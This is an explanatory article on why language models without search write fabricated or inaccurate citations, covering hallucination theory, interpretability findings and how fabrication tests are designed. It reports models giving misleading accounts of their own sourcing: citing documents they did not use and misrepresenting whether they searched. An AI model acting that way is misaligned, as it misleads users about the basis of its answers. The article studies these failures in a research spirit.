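# Citations that language models write without search, and what readers infer from them

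## What a citation tells a reader and what a model without search has to go on

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When a user asks for a source, the model will often write a reference in the proper form, with authors, title, journal and year, even if it cannot look anything up. Some of these references are to real papers, but others are to papers that do not exist.

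The problem became widely known in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 several research groups published counts of invented references in its answers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to fill in references missing from biomedical texts, and all 26 still invented some. The same group's audit of nearly 2.5 million published biomedical papers, covered in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), found far more invented references in early 2026 than in 2023. Language models may not account for all of them. The auditors also name paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, in a passage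 reprinted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026).

### Four claims in one line

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether napping helps memory in old age. The assistant answers that a short afternoon nap improves word recall in people over 65, and adds a reference. It is an imaginary one, like every name and number in it:

> Hartwell J, Osei M, Lindqvist P. Afternoon napping and word recall in older adults. *Sleep and Ageing Quarterly*. 2016;12(3):201–209. doi:10.5555/saq.2016.0412

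A reader who met that line in an article by a human author would normally take four things from it:

- The paper exists.
- Its details are right, so that anyone can find it.
- It supports the sentence about naps.
- The author consulted it.

Scholarly convention holds authors to all four. According to the audit letter that beSpacific quotes, each reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists and supports the claims being made". *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes authors responsible for the accuracy of reference details. They should check those details against a bibliographic database or the original, and should be able to attest that each reference supports its statement.

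When people cite a source, the claim they most often leave unstated is that they consulted it. Roig's guide *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, on the website of the US Office of Research Integrity, describes a researcher who cannot get two papers, paraphrases another article's summary of them, and lists both as references. Readers will assume that the researcher read both papers, and Roig calls the practice deceptive. The honest form is "Smith, as cited in Rodriguez". Roig allows an author to credit a famous discovery without having read the original paper, as long as the text doesn't suggest that the author read it.

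People often break the rule that authors should read what they cite. *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* (Muir, 2002) describes two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who noticed that many misprints in reference lists were identical, a sign that authors were copying references from one another instead of opening the papers. So a human citation doesn't guarantee that the author read the paper either. But a human author could have read it, and an editor can ask whether they did.

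A model without search could not have opened the napping paper while it was answering, even if the paper exists, the details are correct and the trial found what the sentence claims. The exception is a document that the user has pasted into the conversation, which the model can work from. Roig also discusses a case closer to the model's, in which an author read a landmark paper long ago and now cites it from memory, having forgotten some of the details. That author did at least read the paper. A model's training text may have included the whole paper, only its abstract, or only other people's reference lists that cite it, and the finished reference looks the same in each case.

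The model also cannot take responsibility for the citations it writes. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* bars authors from listing an AI tool as an author and makes humans responsible for citing appropriate sources, so anyone who copies the napping reference into a manuscript takes responsibility for it.

### Prediction, stored knowledge and search

A developer trains a language model on an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. Repeated across the whole text, these adjustments leave a great deal of grammar, style and fact in the weights. To write, the software runs the model on the text so far, picks a likely next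 token, adds it, and repeats the process on the longer text.

Training text includes scientific papers and their reference lists, so a model's weights come to hold the general shape of a reference and also some particular references. Researchers call this knowledge *parametric*, since weights are also known as parameters. The model has no stored papers to open, and a fact in the weights carries no label naming the document it came from. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) treats tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training documents as a separate research problem. It also points out that the basic training objective rewards predicting the next word and does not explicitly model whether the resulting statement is true. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) concludes that a false statement from a model involves no intent to deceive,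 and no awareness of accuracy that might have prevented it.

With *search access*, which researchers call retrieval, software around the model sends a query to a search engine or database and adds the text it finds to the model's input. The model then predicts its answer with those passages present. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without search access, the model has only its training and the conversation to draw on. A reference it writes without search access is a *citation from memory*, whether or not the cited work exists.

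A reference's *identifier*, a code that should lead to exactly one work, is especially hard to produce from memory. The code at the end of the napping reference is a digital object identifier, or DOI, which a publisher registers for a single document and a lookup service turns into that document's web page. PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical literature, similarly gives each of its records a number. Because an identifier should lead to only one work, it is quick to test. But it is also nearly arbitrary, so someone who knows roughly what a paper was about can often guess most of its title but not its PubMed number. Topaz and colleagues found that one model gave the exact title of a real study on fat tissue and the heart with a PubMed number that belonged to a paper on orthodontics. A reader who checked only that the number worked would have missed the error.

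### What can become of a request for a source

The napping reference could turn out in several ways, depending on what exists in the world, even if its text stays the same.

| Outcome | What a thorough search turns up | Work exists | Details right | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The paper as listed; people who napped recalled more words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bibliographic error | A paper with that title, but by Hartwell and two other people, or with a different DOI | Yes | No | Perhaps |
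| Misattribution | The paper as listed; napping made no difference to recall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fabricated reference | No work with that title | No | Nothing to compare | Nothing to read |
| Declined | Nothing to look for: the model replied that it could not supply a reliable reference | – | – | – |

A citation can fit more than one row, since a paper cited with the wrong coauthors may also fail to support the sentence. A fabricated reference can also contain real parts. Hartwell might be a real sleep researcher and the journal might exist, and a reader who recognises both will be more inclined to believe that the paper exists too.

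Researchers define fabricated citations differently. Topaz and colleagues count a reference as fabricated if its title matches nothing in four bibliographic indexes, and they treat a real title with wrong coauthors as a lesser fault. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking systems, uses the broader category of "hallucinated" citations, for which no scholarly source can be found that matches all the essential fields (title, authors, venue, year, and link or identifier). Read literally, this includes a real paper cited with one invented coauthor, although the benchmark excludes minor formatting errors. The title test seems more useful to someone looking for the evidence, because it distinguishes nonexistent papers from real ones, which a reader can usually find by title. However, as Topaz and colleagues acknowledge, it may count a real work as fabricated if the indexes lack it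 or the model has heavily reworded its title.

Looking up a paper in an index won't catch a misattribution. Somebody has to read the paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Topaz and colleagues left that step out of their study because it takes expert review.

A fabricated reference does not make the sentence false, but it leaves the reader without a source to check the claim against. Naps may well help recall even if Hartwell's trial never took place. Li and colleagues describe a 2023 test of ChatGPT by Zuccon and co-workers in which the answers were at least partly right far more often than the references existed.

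### Whether the product searched

The same chat product may search for one question and answer the next from memory. According to KPBS's *OpenAI is rolling out a web search feature for ChatGPT* (2024), users at launch could press a search button, or the software would search by itself if the question seemed to call for it. ChatGPT still works this way. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that answers that draw on a search "may include citations", so an answer without links may still be based on a search. A model can also write a neatly formatted reference without searching.

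Products also differ widely in how readily they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models through the companies' programming interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the difference may come from company instructions to the model that users do not normally see. When the team gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts it searched for fell from 634 to 478. Of 690,754 real ChatGPT exchanges that users donated to the project, 42,273 involved a web search, so the model usually answered from memory in those logs. The share of exchanges with a search has been rising, and many exchanges presumably needed no source, so the figure does not show how many requests for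 references were answered without a search.

Even with search turned on, a model may write a citation from memory. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. For roughly one in six, the logs recorded no page visits. Some links in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o models were also missing from the search logs. Either OpenAI had trimmed the logs or the model had written the address from memory, and the researchers could not tell which. An ordinary user, without the logs, has little chance of telling. Those products are now more than a year old, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models still invented web addresses when they had real search results to draw on.

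If a user asks the assistant whether it looked the paper up, the reply is also predicted text. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, and gives citing sources as one example. If the product shows a search record made by the surrounding software, that record is better evidence than anything the model writes about itself.

### A source attached after the answer

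Even a real search may happen too late to inform the answer. Some systems fetch documents and then write from them. Others, as Li and colleagues describe, write the answer first and then look for something to cite. Google used to offer a button in Gemini that searched for web pages similar to, or different from, statements the model had already made. Google cautioned in its help text that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, groups "sources and related content" together, so readers have to work out which links are sources and which are related content.

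Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement. A correct citation is *faithful* if the system retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital can produce "Berlin" from its weights, find a retrieved page that agrees, and cite it. The result looks the same as an answer that the model took from the page. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*, and they regard any citation that a system adds in a separate step after writing as unfaithful by design.

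This also happens when the model has the passages from the start. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. In the question set that included this example, the citations for 52 of 371 cited sentences moved in the same way.

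In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that still gave the original date must have recalled it from memory, because no passage contained it anymore. In the four larger models they tested, at least 89% of these answers from memory carried a citation, close to the share among answers that did come from the passages. Both experiments used open models much smaller than the ones behind the main chat products, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the results show that a model can cite a source for a statement it didn't take from that source.

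A link is still useful when the assistant finds it after writing the claim. If the assistant had found Hartwell's trial only after writing its sentence about naps, the user could open the paper and confirm that it exists, that the details match and that the nappers recalled more words. But a search based on a finished sentence tends to return pages that resemble it. It might miss a trial in which napping had no effect, and someone who had read the trials first might have written a different sentence.

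## How a model composes a reference from memory

Without search access, a model predicts each token of a reference from the user's request and what it has written so far. Some models write a draft before they answer, but the same weights produce the draft.

### One reference, field by field

The imaginary napping reference begins with its authors. The user asked about naps, memory and old age, so the model gives a higher probability to surnames that often appear near those subjects. Once the model has written "Hartwell J", the names that followed Hartwell's in the training text become more likely. If the training text contained few such names, the model still has to write something after the comma, and it tends to pick surnames that suit the field.

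A model can easily write a plausible title because the user's question supplies most of the words. The journal is even easier, because each field has a limited number of them. If the question is about sleep research, for example, even a guess has a fair chance of being right.

The volume and page numbers in a citation are partly predictable. A journal that published volume 12 in 2016 probably published volume 11 in 2015, so a model can choose a volume that fits the year without recalling the paper. The last page can't come before the first, and a short trial report rarely takes up a hundred pages. But the topic and authors don't indicate which page the article starts on.

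The DOI, 10.5555/saq.2016.0412, mixes both kinds of information. In a real DOI, the part before the slash identifies the organisation that registered it, so it recurs across many articles. Here "saq" and "2016" repeat the journal and the year. Only the final 0412 is specific to the article, and no pattern predicts it. A model can therefore write a DOI that is correct except for the last few digits, and that DOI will either fail to resolve or lead to a different paper.

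Models almost never get the format of a reference wrong, because they can learn it from every reference in the training text. Millions of references have a comma between authors and a full stop after the title, whatever papers they cite. But a model could learn the page numbers of Hartwell's paper only from references to that paper. Neat formatting is therefore evidence that the model has seen many references, but not that it has seen this one.

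A long reference also gives the model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each of five co-author names right with probability 0.85. If the errors are independent, the whole list is right with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that has memorised an author list will tend to get all of it right. If the five names were always right or wrong together, the list would be right 85% of the time. If no list had more than one wrong name, the figure would be 25%. A later section gives measured accuracy for author lists.

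### How recall varies with citations

Everyone who cites a paper repeats nearly the same string of names, words and numbers. If that string appears often enough in the training text, the model learns to reproduce it exactly. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using citation counts as a stand-in for how often a reference appeared in the training text.

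Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, 100 in all. The prompt required structured data with no explanation and told the model to leave a field empty if unsure. Niimi then looked for each paper on Google Scholar. Fifteen records were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched nothing.

Niimi compared well-known papers with obscure ones by scoring the records 2, 1 or 0 and splitting them at the median of 818 citations. The upper half averaged 1.245 and the lower half 0.725. A paper that does not exist has no citations, so all 17 fabricated records presumably fell in the lower half, which would account for much of the gap. If they did, the averages imply that 12 of the 49 records in the upper half were completely correct, against 3 of the 34 real papers in the lower half. The difference is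 still clear, though it is based on few records.

For the real papers, Niimi also used a program to score how closely each generated record resembled the true one, with 1 meaning a near-perfect match. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). On the fitted line, a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher. But a record with a high score can still contain serious errors. One record with invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and pages scored 0.798.

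Niimi reports two thresholds. The first, around 90 citations, is the midpoint of a curve fitted to the scores, which Niimi interprets as the start of a shift from composing records to recalling them. The second, 1,248 citations, is the lowest count in a cluster of nearly perfect records. Niimi describes papers above it as memorised almost word for word, and the model reproduced all 12 authors for a paper with 75,567 citations. But it gave the wrong year, journal and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has 12,218 citations. It seems safer to treat 1,248 as the point where near-exact recall first appeared in this sample than as a guarantee for every paper above it.

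The model also learned some fields sooner than others. For the 68 partly correct records, Niimi checked seven fields separately:

| Field | Correlation with citations (log scale) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.602 | Accuracy rises steadily, starting from fairly low counts |
| First author | 0.504 | Accuracy rises steadily, starting from fairly low counts |
| Co-authors | 0.567 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
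| Journal | 0.373 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.305 | Unreliable even for highly cited papers |
| Volume | 0.252 | Unreliable even for highly cited papers |
| Year | 0.038 | No visible trend |

Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in blogs, lectures and ordinary prose, while volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

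The result for years is odd, since a famous paper's year appears almost everywhere its title does. Niimi suggests that the model produces a year when research on the topic was active. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi prints beside the true record, the model wrote 2023. The required format also put the year before the title, so the model had to write a year before it had named the paper.

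The thresholds come from one model, now well over a year old, and one discipline. The model also generated the list of papers, which were mostly well cited. The results might be quite different for a sleep trial with 90 citations. Niimi mentions a later test of 1,000 records in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still invented references, so the general problem persisted after GPT-4.1.

### Blended references

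When the model cannot recall a record exactly, it often combines parts of several real ones. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model listed "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which does not exist. Its first four words match the title of a real paper, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis". Two of the listed surnames belong to researchers who wrote a different marketing paper together, and the journal is real.

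Many paper titles start with similar words, so the opening of a title can often continue in several ways. The model can then write a common continuation instead of the correct one. Because the model is predicting the next token throughout, nothing marks where recall ends and guessing begins.

A model can also blend famous papers, particularly with each other. Ian Goodfellow and co-workers published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 produced a reference titled "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with Goodfellow as first author, the journal of the 2020 article and the year 2023. Niimi counted it as a faulty record of the 2020 paper, but it would probably count as fabricated under the title test that Topaz and colleagues used.

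### Generating and classifying

Blending explains where the parts of an invented reference come from, but not why the model fails to detect that the result is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a statistical explanation for such errors. In one example, which is close to a citation, they asked three chat products for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, with a different year and university. ChatGPT got the university right and missed the year by one.

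Their argument concerns the *base model*, which is the model after it has learned to predict text but before the developer trains it to behave as an assistant. They compare generating a valid statement with classifying a given statement as valid or invalid. Reliably generating valid statements would in effect require separating them from invalid ones, so a model that is bad at classifying should also be bad at generating.

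To make this exact, they call the set of valid outputs *V* and the set of plausible but wrong outputs *E*. They then turn the model into a classifier. It labels an output valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The test items are half real examples and half errors picked at random. If err<sub>iiv</sub> ("is it valid?") is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, and err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, then:

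$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Outputs to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|*E*| should make up about the same share of the model's text as of real text, for example 70% of each, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each adds to the model's own errors. If it accepts a false output, the model gives that output a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true output, the model gave that output too low a probability. A calibrated model produces such low-probability outputs about as often as they occur in real text. True outputs can account for only a little of that frequency, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors.

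Suppose someone asks a base model for a paper's PubMed number. One number is right and many millions are wrong, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |*V*|/|*E*|, is close to zero. If the classifier would misjudge 30% of the test items, a calibrated model must get at least about 60% of its answers wrong. A request for any paper on napping has many correct answers, but there are far more plausible titles that nobody has used, so the ratio is still small. The model can do better on this request because it can name a paper that appeared often in training.

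### Facts that appear once

A model can learn some facts from a pattern, such as the rule for spelling a plural, but it can only memorise others, such as a stranger's birthday. For facts that must be memorised, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the *singleton rate*, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples.

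The idea comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a training set contains a million citations, and 200,000 of them are to works that appear there only once, then about one in five of the next citations will probably be to a work that isn't in the set, and a model that has to complete those citations can only guess.

With *N* training examples and |*E*<sub>c</sub>| possible wrong answers to a given question, the theorem states that, with probability of at least 99%:

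$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

The third term matters for small training sets. With a million examples it is about 0.12, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to 19.5%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an ideal learner could reduce its error rate to about the singleton rate. Real models do worse on references. GPT-4.1 made mistakes in the records of papers with thousands of citations, even though those records had presumably appeared many times in its training text.

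Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier version of the theorem and opens with the example of references to articles that do not exist. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents the later version and contrasts one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar. In a reference, the page numbers are one-off details, while the punctuation around them follows a recurring pattern.

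### What the theorem assumes, and what others dispute

The singleton theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. The last digits of a DOI nearly meet this assumption, but a journal name does not, because the topic and the authors narrow it down. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that people ask questions whose answers are in the data. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where those two assumptions fail.

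Calibration is the assumption that other theorists have examined most closely. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that how strict calibration is depends on how the statements are grouped. If all statements go into one group, a model that gives every statement the same probability can count as calibrated. With finer groups, the model has to match the true probabilities more closely. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form, at a single threshold. They argue that ordinary training produces it, because if scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, training should already have done so.

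*Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound in the general form of the 2023 theorem becomes uninformative once the training text is large compared with the number of statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem with a further assumption about how probability is spread over statements.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover chat products, because developers train those further. Kalai and colleagues reprint a graph in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before that training and much less so afterwards. They say errors are inevitable only for base models, since a system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

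Some researchers doubt that missing knowledge fully explains errors, even in the base facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16–47% of false answers from models trained to follow instructions, the model also gave substantial probability to the right answer. The share rose with model size. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description, where one fact ruled out one of the two. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight set-ups. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Neither study tested references, but a model could plausibly make the same mistake with two papers by similar authors.

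### Grading that rewards a guess

Further training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they looked at gave no credit for declining. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

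They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Declining still scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. In the earlier example, the model has a 44% chance of listing all five co-authors correctly. Under ordinary grading, a guess has an expected score of 0.44 points. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the expected score falls to 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12 and the model would do better to leave the names out.

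The 2025 paper supports this argument about incentives with the survey of benchmarks and a short proof. It does not report an experiment comparing two models trained under different grading rules. Grading also cannot be the only cause, since the theorem predicts errors in base models before anyone has graded them. But the argument could explain why assistants might still invent references after training that was meant to stop them.

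### A known author and the wrong paper

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, for what determines whether it answers a question. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write, which makes this a bibliographic error. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model said that it could not confidently name a paper.

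To find out why, the team built a more readable copy of parts of the model. The copy is made of *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a sport or a person's name. They traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the results by changing those features in the original model.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen them. A second group, the "known answer" features, responds to familiar people and subjects and suppresses the first group. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates the second group, and the model answers. Batson's name activated none of the "known answer" features they had identified, and the model declined to answer.

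Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's. The proposed explanation is that recognising the name suppressed "can't answer" even though the model could not recall a paper by him. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

The interventions mostly fit this account. When the team strongly suppressed the "known answer" features in the Karpathy prompt, the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated those features in the Batson prompt, the model invented an answer. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which the team took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

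The paper gives one example of each kind of citation request, all from one model that newer ones have replaced. The team reports that its method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are among the successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows that familiarity with a name can trigger a false citation, but not how many false citations begin that way.

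### Familiarity and declining in later models

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) supports the link between familiarity and answering in another model, Google's Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Shifting the activity along that direction moved the refusal rate between 24% and 100% for well-known names, and between 73% and zero for unknown ones.

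Of the 12 models in that study, though, only Gemma-4-12B declined unprompted. Brzezinka's earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes a family of Polish models that wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, although their internal activity separated those names almost perfectly from famous ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that some models often declined when asked about little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography. A model can evidently have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to act on it.

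Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how that signal gets lost in ten small open models. Just before each answer began, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to decline. On questions with no available answer, the tendency to answer was stronger 27% of the time on average, even though the comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well overall. The parts of the model that favoured declining acted in later layers than those that favoured answering, and often too weakly to reverse the decision.

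That is almost the opposite of the sequence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model declined by default and recognition switched that default off. The difference may come from how the developers trained the models, or from the questions, since Nguyen and colleagues did not ask for references. Under both accounts, a model could write a false answer while some of its internal activity points towards declining.

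In Brzezinka's earlier study, obscure real people and invented ones got similar familiarity scores. If the same is true of papers, a model that acted on the signal by declining whenever a title was unfamiliar would avoid many fabricated references, but it would also withhold real papers that few people have cited.

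## Setting up a test for invented references

To measure how often a model invents references, a tester asks it for sources with search switched off and looks each one up. The rate depends on easily overlooked choices, such as the wording of the request and how closely a title has to match that of a real publication.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran one of the largest tests for invented references, covering ten models and four fields: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. A program extracted 69,557 references from the models' answers and looked them up in three indexes. By Naser's count, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The ten models were small or mid-sized, and several developers have since released newer ones. The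 study is still a useful example because its appendix and tables are detailed enough to trace how each design choice affected the figures.

### Switching search off and choosing topics

A tester who uses a company's programming interface (API) can leave the search tool out of the request. In a chat product, the tester has to turn it off in the settings. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, turned it off in three paid chat products, which they used because most clinicians use models that way. However, a chat product's hidden instructions from the company may affect the answers.

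The tester should confirm from the records that no search took place. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, describe the traces that a search leaves in API responses. OpenAI's responses list the search calls, Anthropic's contain blocks of search results, and Google's include "grounding" data with the queries and web addresses. The tester can also ask the model for the details of a paper published last week. If the model gives them all correctly, it has almost certainly searched.

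Some published rates combine results with and without search. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with search on and off and combined the results in its main figures, so those figures don't describe citations from memory alone.

The choice of topics can greatly change the result. Naser classed 26.6% of references in AI and language processing as invented, but 50.1% in structural engineering. To avoid topics that happen to favour one result, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, drew 144 questions at random from a pool of 240, with 24 in each of six subject groups.

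### Wording the request

The simplest request is for a list of papers on a topic, as in Naser's test, which lets the model choose papers it remembers well. Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a paragraph of academic prose with a reference list, which is closer to how people write but ties the references to particular statements. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference missing from a published passage. This leaves the model much less choice, and there may be no famous paper that fits a narrow passage. Rao and Callison-Burch named a real paper and asked for its details. Their method is good for counting bibliographic errors but little help in estimating how often a model would invent a paper, because the user has already supplied a real one.

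Instructions about quantity also matter. Xu and colleagues demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out explanations, apologies and empty lists, so a model could not decline without disobeying. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, so a model confident of only five would have to break one of the two instructions.

Naser also reports that models invented 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for "seminal" work. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. A difference in this direction is plausible, because models have probably seen fewer mentions of recent papers in training. But according to the appendix, one prompt asked for "the most important and influential papers" and the other for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)", so the prompts differed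 in more than the date. Zhao, Tang and Qian made a cleaner comparison by adding a range of publication years to their standard request. The share of GPT-4o's references that they could confirm fell from 23.5% to 1.9%.

Naser's 74.1% and 55.0% also can't describe the same set of references as the rates for individual models. Naser classed 29,028 of all 69,557 references as invented, or 41.7%, which is lower than any weighted average of 74.1% and 55.0% could be.

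The appendix suggests an explanation. Naser also gave the models a list of real papers and asked them to pick five. The ten model totals add up to exactly 69,557, so they apparently include these picks, while the "recent" and "seminal" rates probably cover only references from memory. If every pick counted as real, about 45,000 references from memory would produce the 29,028 invented ones at those rates. Across 101 topics, two wordings, three repeats and ten models, that is about 7.4 references per answer, close to the eight that the prompt asked for. However, the chi-squared statistic that Naser reports for the comparison is only about half what 45,000 references would give, so the explanation remains uncertain. The two rates are best used only as evidence that models do worse when asked for recent work.

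The supplied list also makes the models harder to compare. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano each produced at most about half as many references as the other models. Naser suggests that they may cite only when confident. But if they wrote fewer references from memory and still picked five from each list, the picks would make up a larger share of their total and lower their apparent rate of invented references.

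### A control without a request for references

Naser also ran 3,030 prompts that asked for an explanation of a topic instead of a list of papers. The program found no references in the answers, and Naser concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic".

The control can't support that conclusion, because its prompts prohibited citations. The system instructions (which the model receives before the user's message) ruled out papers, authors and references, and the user's message repeated the ban. The zero therefore shows that the models followed an instruction, not what they do when nobody mentions citations.

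The program was also stricter for the control than for the other prompts. It counted text as a reference only if it included at least two of three things: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. "Hartwell (2016) found that naps improve recall" has only an author and year, so the program would have missed it. Every prompt also asked for an explanation of one of the same 101 technical topics. None asked for a grant application or a legal brief, where a model might add references without being told to.

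A better control would ask the same questions without mentioning citations, include some tasks where references are customary, and use one extraction rule throughout. Even if the models gave no references, the result would only show that they don't cite unless asked. It wouldn't explain why some of the references they write when asked are false, or why the ten models differed so much given the same requests.

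### Repeating requests and extracting references

A model usually picks its next token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different references. Naser sent each prompt three times. Zhao, Tang and Qian set the randomness to zero and used one wording per question. This makes their results easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much the results depend on the wording. Topaz and colleagues used two wordings and repeated runs.

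A program then has to find the references in each answer and split them into fields such as title, authors and year. Answers that the program can't read may distort the fabrication rate. Xu and colleagues left these answers out of their rates, and one model produced the required format only 49% of the time. If that model was more likely to break the format when its confidence was low, the remaining answers would make it look less prone to fabrication than it was. Zhao, Tang and Qian kept references that they couldn't split and labelled them unresolved.

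Extraction errors can also make real references look invented. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and found no match for 4.9% on the first attempt. Many of these were badly split titles or non-academic sources such as news articles. Removing the non-academic sources and extracting the titles again reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar.

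### Matching references to real papers

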